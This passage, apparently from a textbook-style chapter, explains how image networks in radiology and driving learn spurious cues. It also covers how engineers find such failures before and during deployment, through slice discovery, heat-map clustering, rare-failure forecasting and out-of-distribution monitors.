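A second network, trained only to identify the hospital, was right on more than 99.9 percent of images from these two hospitals. The images therefore contained enough information to identify the hospital, but this doesn't prove that the pneumonia network used it. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5 percent of patients had pneumonia, and only the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

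| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the network did better on images from the hospitals it was trained on and worse on images from Indiana. The improvement is well established, but the decline is less certain because only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia. The 95 percent interval around the Indiana score of 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730.

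The heat maps in the study are weaker evidence because they come from the network that identified the hospital and cannot show what the pneumonia network used. They highlight a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Covering the token would probably not help much, because when Zech and colleagues divided each NIH image into 49 squares, an average of 36 squares were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent certainty.

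Networks trained at one hospital also did worse at the other. AUC fell from 0.750 to 0.695 for the NIH network and from 0.802 to 0.717 for the Mount Sinai network. Part of this drop may come from the labels, since Mount Sinai's labelling software counted an image as positive even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

### COVID-19 and marks on the X-ray

Early in the pandemic, several research groups trained COVID-19 detectors on positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a detector. They combined 408 positive images from an online collection, drawn from scientific papers and websites, with 112,120 older NIH images. The network did well on new images from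 these sources but lost half of its predictive performance on images from Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did worse on images from the original sources, even though the Spanish positive and negative images came from the same region.

DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the gap. Simpler models had just as large a gap, so the network's complexity did not cause it. Different labels were another possible cause, because published images probably show visible disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look clear. But the gap remained when they counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

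Heat maps then suggested that the network often used the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, the image edges and the shoulders. Because heat maps can only suggest what drives the output, DeGrave and colleagues edited the images to test this. Swapping the letters between a positive and a negative image divided the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about 280 for the positive image and multiplied them by about a million for the negative one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these swaps lowered the positive image's score as much, and only four raised the negative image's score more. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative image multiplied the odds by about 700.

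These edits are direct evidence that the letters and the patient's position affected the output. The figures are for individual images, though, so they don't measure how often such cues determined a diagnosis.

Testing a network at another hospital may not expose its reliance on a spurious cue if the cue also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back, almost as well at new hospitals as at the original ones. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both the training and test hospitals, a network that relied on sex could still pass the external test.

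Researchers can also search the data itself for cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* did this with networks that each respond to a single kind of cue. It found differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, a dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other kinds of cues.

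### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

In a pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall makes the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, which is visible on later X-rays. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on the NIH images. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors, noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain, and then labelled the test images by whether a drain was present.

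The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Since 80 percent of the cases had a drain, the overall score mainly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already treated. The network did much worse on untreated cases, which can be life-threatening.

Relabelling the images established the gap but not its cause. Cases with drains may also have been easier to see, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected those cases to be labelled more accurately. Nobody removed a drain from an image to see whether the output changed. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides stronger evidence that networks rely on the drain. Confidence in a pneumothorax was higher when a drain was present, even among patients labelled as not having a pneumothorax, though some of them may have been recovering from one. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) also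 found that performance fell without the images showing drains, both on the NIH data and on CheXpert, a collection from Stanford.

Newer models have the same weakness to varying degrees. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six models trained on X-rays paired with text. Five were better at detecting pneumothorax in images with drains. The sixth did no better than chance at this task on another dataset, so its performance had little room to fall on images without drains.

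In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the features of one of these models, MedCLIP. The AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than in 2019. But software had produced the drain labels for patients without pneumothorax, and three of the five images the researchers inspected contained a drain the software had missed. Such errors put images with drains in the group without them, which could hide part of the gap.

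Masking parts of a chest X-ray can show whether a network relies on cues outside the lungs, even if nobody has identified those cues. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained networks on PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays. Networks trained on whole images detected all five conditions studied better with the lungs blacked out than with only the lungs visible. A network trained on images with a rectangle containing the lungs removed still detected pneumonia with an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.60 for a model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the X-ray view.

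This is strong evidence that useful cues lie outside the lungs, but not all of them are necessarily spurious, because some signs of disease appear at the edge of the lungs or beyond. Blacked-out images also differ from those used to train the whole-image networks. The same researchers found that a glaucoma detector's performance fell close to chance when they removed the relevant part of the eye from the images.

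Showing a network only the lungs is a risky way to remove spurious cues from chest X-rays. In *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025), tight masks lowered the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, and looser masks recovered only part of the loss. The networks may have lost spurious cues, genuine signs of disease or both.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

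*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a US research project from the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a weight. But another model, built from readable rules, had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

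AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that when the researchers asked the project's doctors about this, they said the pattern was probably real. Hospitals considered asthmatic patients high-risk and often sent them straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. In a 2017 talk, Caruana added that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. Both explanations are plausible, but they are the doctors' and researchers' interpretations of the data, not experimental results.

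The team decided not to use the neural networks on patients. It assumed that they had also learned the asthma pattern, which it could have repaired, but it could not tell what other dangerous patterns they contained. For example, pregnant women might also have received more intensive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. The team chose logistic regression instead, which had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but people could find the weight for asthma and change it.

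Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients. It again learned the asthma pattern, and it also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk. The researchers suspected the same cause.

Whether the correlation was spurious depends on the decision. If $t$ is the care a patient receives, then

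$$P(\text{death}\mid\text{asthma})=\sum_t P(t\mid\text{asthma})\,P(\text{death}\mid\text{asthma},t).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 percent of asthmatic patients get intensive care and 6 percent of them die, while 30 percent of asthmatic patients without it die. The overall death rate for asthmatic patients is then 7.2 percent, below the 10.9 percent among all patients in the dataset. A hospital could safely use this correlation to predict its number of deaths under existing care. But the correlation is spurious for deciding whether to send asthmatic patients home, because they would then miss intensive care, which changes $P(t\mid\text{asthma})$, and their death rate could rise to 30 percent.

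An external test might well have missed the problem. If doctors everywhere treat asthma as an emergency, the correlation holds at every hospital until a hospital acts on the model's predictions. Similarly, chest drains could help a program search old records for pneumothorax, but a patient arriving in an emergency department does not have a drain yet.

Deleting the asthma feature would not fully solve the problem, because related features such as wheezing could partly replace it. The hospital needs to know how often asthmatic patients die without intensive care, but the data contain few who went without it. Closing this coverage gap by experiment would mean withholding care from people who need it.

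### Does removing a cue at one hospital help at another?

Networks can also infer a patient's age, sex and race from an X-ray. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained 3,456 networks on X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other collections. They measured fairness mainly by comparing how often the networks missed disease in different groups. For an enlarged heart, ordinary networks' miss rates differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80.

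Some training methods, including group DRO and adversarial training, closed this gap in Boston with little loss of accuracy. Group DRO had also helped on Waterbirds. In adversarial training, a second network learns to predict the patient's group from the first network's features, while the first learns features that make this prediction fail.

Fairness did not transfer reliably to the other hospitals, though accuracy did. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient attribute. In five of them, networks with smaller gaps between groups in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more, the gaps in Boston and elsewhere had only a weak positive correlation. A shift can also create a gap by affecting groups differently. One network trained at Stanford misclassified ill women and ill men as healthy at almost the same rate there. In Boston, the rate rose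 by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

Removing demographic information worked better than selecting for equal error rates. Across 42 tests at other sites, the networks whose features revealed least about the patient's group had smaller gaps on average than those with the smallest gaps in Boston. Adversarial training also gave the smallest average gap of the six training methods. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) had reported a similar benefit: making a network ignore whether the X-ray beam had passed through the patient from front to back improved its performance at an outside hospital.

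However, demographic information is hard to remove completely. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) erased the demographic information that a linear model could extract from the features of large pretrained X-ray models. This reduced the disparity between age groups, but a small neural network could still recover the patient's sex from one model's features with an AUC of 0.994.

Removing a cue can also do harm. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) argues that removing demographic information can introduce new bias. Sex, for example, is a real risk factor for breast cancer. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) likewise warns that forcing a model to ignore the hospital or scanner can remove real information about disease severity. It also notes that a model may encode a cue without relying on it, so engineers need editing tests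 like those of DeGrave and colleagues.

Large models for tissue slides also encode site cues. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten models and found that all strongly encoded the medical centre. When a model misclassified an image of a cancer, the cause was often the image's similarity to images of other cancers from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a later comparison of 20 models, where robustness tended to increase with the amount of training data. No model was fully robust, and correcting both the stain colours and the models' features did not eliminate the drop in performance between centres.

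### Models for a single hospital

If site-specific cues fail only when a model moves, they would be useful to a hospital that trained its own model and never moved it. At Mount Sinai, 41.1 percent of portable X-rays from the wards showed pneumonia, compared with 32.8 percent of those from the emergency department. If an image shows signs that are twice as common with pneumonia as without it, Bayes' rule gives a 58 percent probability of pneumonia for a ward patient and 49 percent for an emergency patient. A network that recognises the department can use this difference, and it will be more accurate as long as the rates hold.

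Networks may infer a patient's department from the equipment used to take the image. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's ward and emergency images apart every time. They later discovered that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers. If the emergency department bought the wards' model of scanner, a network that relied on this difference would start giving emergency patients the higher probability it gives ward patients. The hospital could avoid this by entering the department as a separate input, which staff can see and correct. A doctor who already knows where the patient is may also count that information twice, once in the model's score and again in their own judgement.

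A single hospital's data can also change for other reasons. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) examined a COVID-19 model at one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on patients from the first year of the pandemic but 0.67 on a second group from a partly overlapping period that ended eleven months later. The disease and the patients may have changed over that time, or the first test set may have been unusually easy.

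Local training does not prevent the asthma problem, because the misleading pattern came from how the hospital itself treated patients. A model that changes treatment can also affect the data used to train later models. Small hospitals also have few cases to learn from. The Indiana collection had only 39 images with pneumonia, too few to both train a reliable local model and test it.

Local models are therefore easiest to justify at a large hospital that knows which cues its model uses, tracks changes in equipment and patients, and tests the model separately in each department. Testing the model at other hospitals is still worthwhile, even if it will never be used there, because a large drop in performance can reveal a cue that the original hospital had not noticed.

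## Finding failures before deployment

A standard test set rarely exposes these failures, because it has the same gaps and spurious correlations as the training set. A larger test set of the same kind only gives a more precise estimate of the same misleading accuracy.

Simulated test data can also contain too few examples of dangerous situations. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that uses pictures of a driver's eyes to work out where the driver is looking. The simulator UnityEyes generates the pictures, each with a randomly chosen head angle. Very few show the head turned as far as it will go, where one eye is barely visible, so the network can score well on average and still fail whenever a driver turns that far. Under ISO/PAS 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, engineers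 can set an accuracy target, but they remain liable for hazardous scenarios missing from the test set.

### Fifty networks with the same score

Because of underspecification, two networks with identical test scores may behave differently in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) isolates this effect with 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. All 50 had the same architecture and settings and were trained on the same ImageNet pictures. They differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training pictures.

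The copies had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test pictures, averaging 75.9 percent with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. With 50,000 test pictures, the random choice of pictures would change a score by only about 0.2 points, so the copies really did differ. If their accuracies followed a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 copies would be about 11 points apart. The copies differed much less on brightened pictures, where accuracy averaged 60.7 percent with a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

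The training pictures contain little information about how a network should treat large square blocks of colour. Many settings of the weights fit the pictures equally well, and the seed determines which one training reaches. The paper reports a similar result for networks that look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Networks that differed only in their seed did about equally well on photographs from camera types in the training data, but their results varied more on a camera type that was absent from it.

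The results of a stress test therefore apply only to the network tested, not to others trained the same way, so engineers have to repeat the tests whenever they retrain. They could train the network 50 times and keep the version that is most accurate on pixelated pictures, but it would still get about three quarters of them wrong, and it might not be the most accurate on foggy ones.

### Stress tests and the causes they reveal

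Engineers can measure accuracy separately on slices of the test data, such as pedestrians at night. This can reveal a coverage gap or a shortcut that fails for a particular group, but engineers cannot tell which from the score alone. A detector that misses children may have trained on too few examples of them, or it may have learned to rely on height. Counting the children in the training data helps distinguish these causes.

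Slice tests need labels for the property that defines the slice, and enough pictures. Wheelchair users make up 0.5 percent of the shuttle's pictures, so a test set of 10,000 contains about 50 of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, the margin on their error rate is 17 percentage points, compared with about one point for the whole set. Testing many slices also produces false alarms. Ten factors with four values each give 720 pairs of conditions. If a detector has no weak slices, a test that wrongly flags 5 percent of slices would flag 36 of these pairs on average. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5 percent, engineers have to divide the permitted error probability for each test by 720. With 625 pictures in each slice, this increases the margin from 4.9 to 8.8 points.

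Another option is to test the network on shifted data, such as pictures from a different town or hospital, or pictures with added blur. This can expose reliance on a cue that nobody has thought of, but only if the cue stops working in the new data. Some of the cues that the COVID-19 detectors relied on also worked at the new hospital. A low score is also ambiguous, because it could mean either that the network relied on a cue or that the pictures were unfamiliar.

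Editing pictures shows more clearly what causes a failure. Engineers could take 1,000 pictures of people on zebra crossings and erase the stripes. If the detector found 970 people before the edit and finds 700 after it, the people cannot explain the loss, because they are the same in both sets. The edit may have left marks that confuse the network, so the engineers should also erase equally large patches of plain road, much as DeGrave and colleagues swapped random patches of X-rays. The edited pictures need no new labels, because the people in them are unchanged. However, engineers have to suspect the stripes before they can run this test, and editing existing pictures will not reveal that the collection contains no mattresses.

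### Simulations that search for failures

If a simulator draws its scenes at random, a rare failure is as rare in simulation as on the road, though simulation costs less than driving. A search finds failures sooner. The search program runs a scene, records how close the shuttle came to hitting someone, and then alters the scene slightly, perhaps by making the pedestrian step out half a second later or lowering the sun. It keeps the alterations that brought the shuttle closer to a collision and repeats. This tests the whole vehicle, unlike a test on single pictures, so it can also find a braking rule that goes wrong after a correct detection. It is well suited to finding coverage gaps where familiar conditions occur in unfamiliar combinations.

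The number of failures found in such a search doesn't directly measure how often they will happen, because the search is designed to find them. Importance weights can correct for this. Suppose smoke fills one real scene in 100,000 but half of 1,000 simulated ones, and the shuttle fails in 200 of the 500 smoky scenes. Each of these failures gets a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. Adding the weights and dividing by the 1,000 simulated scenes gives an estimated four failures in smoke per million real scenes.

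Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* that this approach works only if the altered mix of scenes covers every region where failures occur, and that designing such a mix generally requires the information the test is supposed to supply. For example, if smoke causes failures but the simulator has no smoke, the estimate will include no failures from smoke.

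### Automatic slice discovery

A radiologist looked through a pneumothorax network's errors and noticed that it missed patients without chest drains. *Slice discovery* automates part of this work. A program takes a trained network and a set of labelled images, and searches for groups of images that the network performs badly on and that a person could describe in a few words.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, built such a program around CLIP, a model that converts both pictures and phrases into lists of numbers, so that a picture ends up close to a phrase that describes it. Domino converts each test picture in this way and sorts the pictures into slices $S_j$ by maximising

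$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma},$$

where $z_i$ is the list of numbers for picture $i$, $y_i$ its correct label and $\hat y_i$ the network's answer. The factor with $z_i$ favours slices of similar-looking pictures. The other two favour slices in which the network makes the same kind of error, and $\gamma$ sets how much that counts. Domino then averages the pictures in each slice, subtracts the average for their class, and searches a list of phrases for the one closest to the result.

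To measure how well Domino works, Eyuboglu and colleagues set up 1,235 cases, each with a known weak slice. Some slices were rare in the training data, some contradicted a correlation in it, and some had many wrong labels. Domino found 36 percent of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On ordinary photographs, the first phrase it chose correctly named 35 percent of the rare slices and 41 percent of the correlation slices.

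Domino is more useful for finding coverage gaps than shortcuts. On correlation slices, a naive method that only separated correct answers, false alarms and misses did better, probably because a shortcut causes false alarms and misses in different situations. If a detector relies on zebra crossings to detect people, its false alarms are mostly empty crossings and its misses are mostly people elsewhere. CLIP's advantage over the network's own internal features also shrank on correlation slices, which makes sense because a network that relies on a cue has to represent it.

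The search succeeds 36 percent of the time, so finding nothing is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Eyuboglu and colleagues themselves worry about a false sense of security. The program also cannot find a weak slice if the test set contains no examples of it. *FailureAtlas* (2025) makes this objection to slice discovery in general, and instead actively searches for failures in models that generate pictures from text.

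### What people conclude from a slice

An engineer still has to infer a claim such as "the detector misses stop signs in snow" from a group of pictures, and may get it wrong. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) gave 15 computer-science students groups of photographs in which a network had failed to find an object, such as a train or a giraffe. Each group was chosen by Domino, by another program called PlaneSpot, or at random from the network's errors. For each group, the students wrote down where they thought the network did badly. The researchers then measured the network's accuracy on other photographs that fitted the description. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points below the average for that object.

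By this measure, 73 percent of the descriptions were correct for Domino, 49 percent for PlaneSpot and 35 percent for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. These figures cover 136 of the 180 descriptions, because the others had too few matching photographs to check.

A student's description of a slice was no more likely to be correct when it fitted most of the photographs. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for all slices from the two programs. Three students saw each slice, and all three described the same group for only a quarter of these slices.

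Johnson and colleagues suspect that the programs mislead because they pick out errors. Suppose the shuttle's test set has 500 pictures of people with umbrellas, and the detector misses 10 of them, the same 2 percent as for everyone else. A program that gathers those 10 pictures produces a coherent slice, and an engineer who looks at it will conclude that umbrellas are the problem, because it leaves out the 490 pictures in which the detector found the person. Checking a description against new pictures takes less work than a month of filming umbrellas.

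### Grouping failures by their heat maps

Fahmy and colleagues, at the University of Luxembourg, group failing pictures by what the network relied on instead of by what the pictures look like. Their program, HUDD, starts from a *heat map*, which gives each part of a picture or network a score for how much it contributed to the output. HUDD computes the scores backwards, from the output towards the picture. If unit $k$ has relevance $R_k$, then unit $i$ in the layer below receives

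$$R_i=\sum_k \frac{a_i\,w_{ik}^{+}}{\sum_{m} a_{m}\,w_{mk}^{+}}\;R_k,$$

where $a_i$ is the unit's activity and $w_{ik}^{+}$ is the weight of its connection to $k$, or zero if the weight is negative. If a unit with a relevance of 10 received inputs of 3 and 1 from two units below it, they get 7.5 and 2.5.

HUDD does this for every misclassified test picture and every layer. Within each layer, it puts all scores on a common scale and measures the distance between each pair of heat maps. Each picture starts as its own cluster, and HUDD repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variation within clusters. It picks the number of clusters beyond which more splitting barely makes them tighter, then keeps the layer with the tightest clusters. Engineers look at a few pictures from each cluster and decide what they have in common.

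The researchers tried HUDD on six networks from the car industry, several of them from IEE, a supplier of sensors that monitor drivers. Each network failed on between 506 and 5,371 pictures, which HUDD sorted into 11 to 20 clusters. An engineer who checked five pictures from each cluster would have to look at no more than 100 for each network.

For the network that tracks a driver's gaze, the clusters of failures had different causes. In two clusters, the pupil was barely visible because the eye was closed or the simulator had produced an unlikely head position. In two others, the gaze was close to the border between two directions, such as top centre and top right. A fifth contained eyes looking straight ahead, which was not one of the eight directions the network could choose. More pictures of borderline gazes might help the network distinguish neighbouring directions, but it could not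 classify a straight-ahead gaze correctly without a ninth option.

*Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) explains that in functional safety work, engineers then estimate how likely and how dangerous each of these situations is, and choose a countermeasure, which need not be retraining. For borderline cases, *HUDD* (2022) suggests a second camera at a different angle. When Fahmy and colleagues did retrain, using new pictures chosen for their similarity to the clusters, accuracy rose by up to 30.24 percentage points.

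HUDD needs access to the network's internals, which a company that buys the network from a supplier may not have. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) replaces the heat maps with features from a separate network trained on ImageNet. Its program, SAFE, reduces these features from 512 numbers per picture to 256 and looks for dense clusters of points. On a network that judges the position of a driver's head, SAFE produced 20 clusters, including one for pictures where the left eye is hidden from the camera and one for pictures where the right eye is hidden. For this example, the paper reports 1,580 errors among 2,825 test pictures, but its stated accuracy of 88 percent would mean about 340.

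Both programs call their groups "root cause clusters", but a cluster only shows what some failing pictures share, which may not be what caused the failures. Hidden pupils might be just as common among pictures that the network gets right, as with the umbrellas. SAFE's clusters also reflect the network's own computation less directly, since another network supplies the features. If there are too few failures of one kind to form a dense cluster, SAFE discards them as noise, and these may be the rare cases that engineers most need to see.

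### Cues that nobody suspects

An explanation is useful only if the person reading it recognises the problem. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They deliberately taught networks shortcuts by adding artificial signals to the training pictures, some easy to see, such as a tag, and others hard to see, such as a blurred background. They then examined the networks using heat maps, tests for a chosen concept, and lists of the training pictures that most influenced an answer.

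These methods were ineffective when the user did not know which signal to look for, especially when the signal was hard to notice, as blur is. A heat map that highlights the background does not show whether the network is relying on the blur or the grass. Some heat maps also suggested that a network relied on a planted signal when it did not. An engineer could therefore miss a real shortcut and spend weeks trying to remove one that the network does not use.

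Recent work answers part of this objection by changing the network. A *concept bottleneck model* first estimates properties that people understand, such as whether a skin lesion is asymmetric, and then computes its label from those estimates alone. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses this structure for slice discovery. It overwrites each estimate in turn and measures how much the label's probabilities change, to find the concepts that matter most to the errors. It then groups the failures by their estimates for these concepts and describes each group by the concepts its members share. Konforti and colleagues argue that explanations from a separate model, as in Domino, only approximate the source of an error and may add biases of their own. On several benchmarks, their method recovered known biases better than earlier methods did.

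This makes the explanation more faithful, but it can still use only the concepts on the list. If blur is not on the list, it can affect the label only by distorting the estimate of another concept. Engineers would then learn that the network misjudges asymmetry in some group of pictures, which is a useful clue, but they would not learn that blur is the reason. The method also requires a network of this type, and most existing detectors are built differently.

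*GH-ESD* (2025) generates hypotheses about what an object detector gets wrong and uses a vision-language model to check them against particular regions of the images. Its benchmark consists of real detector failures that experts marked by hand. This method may well suggest a cue that the engineers overlooked, but a slight difference in sharpness between two hospitals' scanners would be much harder to describe in words.

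### How much failure-free driving is enough?

Road testing does not require anyone to guess why a vehicle might fail, but it takes an enormous distance. Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation did the calculation in *Driving to Safety*. Traffic in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, showing with 95 percent confidence that a driverless vehicle does no worse requires

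$$\frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09\times 10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. A fleet of 100 vehicles that drove day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. If one person died during the test, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

Measuring the fatality rate takes longer than putting an upper bound on it. A count of $k$ deaths varies by about $\sqrt k$ by chance, so estimating the rate to within 20 percent with 95 percent confidence requires about $(1.96/0.2)^2 \approx 96$ deaths. At the human fatality rate, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many, which would take 400 years. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing autonomous vehicles are 20 percent safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles, or 500 years.

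Fleets have since grown. The roughly 4,500 vehicles in Waymo's November recall would cover 275 million miles in about 100 days at the same nonstop pace. But these vehicles are already in service, so the public bears the risk while the evidence accumulates. The calculation also assumes that the miles resemble future use and that the software doesn't change during that time.

Injuries are more common than deaths, so testing for them takes fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock use a human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. At that rate, 3.9 million miles without an injury would show with 95% confidence that the software injures people no more often than human drivers do. This would be weak evidence about deaths unless the ratio of deaths to injuries is the same for software as for people. For example, a vehicle that never hits the car in front but occasionally drives into deep water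 could go millions of miles without an injury and still have a higher death rate than human drivers.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Near misses contain information about failures that have not happened yet. Jones and colleagues used this in 2025 to forecast rare behaviour of language models from small tests. Their method gives each case a risk score and assumes that, among the highest scores, the share $S(\tau)$ of cases above a score $\tau$ falls along a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

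$$\log S(\tau)\approx a\tau+b.$$

Researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test, relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of scenes that score above it, and extend the line to higher scores. If one scene in 100 scores above 2 and one in 1,000 above 3, the line predicts that one in a million will score above 6.

Schwarzer and Niekum worked out when such forecasts go wrong. The difference between the forecast and the worst score that actually occurs is

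$$T+C-G+\text{remainder}.$$

$T$ comes from fitting a line to so few scores. For nearly any practical choice of sizes, it makes the forecast too high on average, which is the safe direction. $C$ comes from any bend in the true curve and can have either sign. $G$ arises when the test lacks a rare, dangerous kind of case that occurs in deployment, and it makes the forecast too low.

Suppose a score above 7 means a collision. The line from the example then predicts one collision in ten million scenes. Now suppose that one scene in 100,000 contains smoke and that every smoky scene scores above 7. A test of 1,000 scenes has only a 1 percent chance of including a smoky one, so the line will almost certainly look the same. Near misses in clear weather can't be used to estimate the risk from smoke, and the true collision rate would be about 100 times the forecast.

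Schwarzer and Niekum found such forecasting errors in real data as well as in tests designed to produce them. They took toxic prompts from a collection of people's conversations with chatbots and scored each prompt by the probability that the model's reply would begin with a word from a blocklist. For all eleven language models they tried, which had 270 million to 32 billion weights, the forecast worst-case probability was lower than the actual one.

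One proposal is to fine-tune the model until its failures become easier to forecast. In one experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32 percent of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Fine-tuning reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on passwords not used in training, and the highest probability of a leak also fell. The fall in leak probability depended on a rule that blocked changes that would raise a risk score. In a run without the rule, forecasts improved because the model got worse, with the highest probability of a leak rising from about 11 percent to over 50 percent. The fine-tuning also needs a large set of scored cases like those the model will meet in deployment, which engineers lack when a danger is new to them.

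Engineers can estimate how often a known but rare failure occurs by altering the model to make the failure common. Measuring the rate directly to within 20 percent takes about 96 failures, or nearly ten million outputs if one in 100,000 fails. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a way to avoid this for language models whose fine-tuning has made a failure rare. The method reverses the change that fine-tuning made to the model's raw scores, then continues in the same direction past the original model until the failure is frequent. The logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line as the scores change, so engineers can estimate the fine-tuned model's failure rate from a modest number of the altered models' outputs. The estimate covers only the failure that they chose to amplify.

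## Detecting unfamiliar inputs during operation

Testing before release misses some failures, so engineers also use a *runtime monitor*, a component that checks the network during operation and triggers a fallback when it classifies an output as unsafe. Many monitors rely on *out-of-distribution (OOD) detection*, which means deciding whether an input is unlike the training data. With such a monitor, a driverless shuttle might slow down for a mattress in the road even if its training data contained no images of mattresses.

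### A score, a threshold and a response

An OOD detector gives each input $x$ a score $S(x)$, which should be higher the less the input resembles the training data. If the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the monitor raises an alarm and the vehicle responds, for example by slowing down. Engineers can choose $\tau$ without any unfamiliar pictures, for example by setting it so that 5 percent of the validation pictures score above it.

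Three common scores work with a network that is already trained. They are the *maximum softmax probability*, the *energy* and the *Mahalanobis distance*:

$$S_{\text{softmax}}(x)=-\max_k c_k$$

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x)=-\ln\sum_k e^{s_k}$$

$$S_{\text{Mahalanobis}}(x)=\min_k\,(z-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k)$$

Here $s_k$ is the network's raw score for label $k$, and $c_k$ is its softmax confidence in that label. The list $z$ contains the picture's features, taken from the layer before the raw scores. The average of these features over training pictures with label $k$ is $\mu_k$, and the matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the features vary around those averages.

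Softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores, so a picture with raw scores of 10 and 0 gets the same confidence as one with 2 and −8. Their energies are about −10 and −2, so the second picture counts as less familiar under the energy score. The Mahalanobis distance uses the features instead of the raw scores. It measures how far they are from the nearest class average, relative to their usual spread. A deviation of 3 adds 9 to the score if a feature typically varies by 1, but only 0.09 if it typically varies by 10.

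*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) sorts the training pictures into clusters and records the lowest and highest value of many of the network's internal quantities in each cluster. A new picture's score is the number of its values that fall outside the ranges of the cluster it fits best.

### Benchmark results

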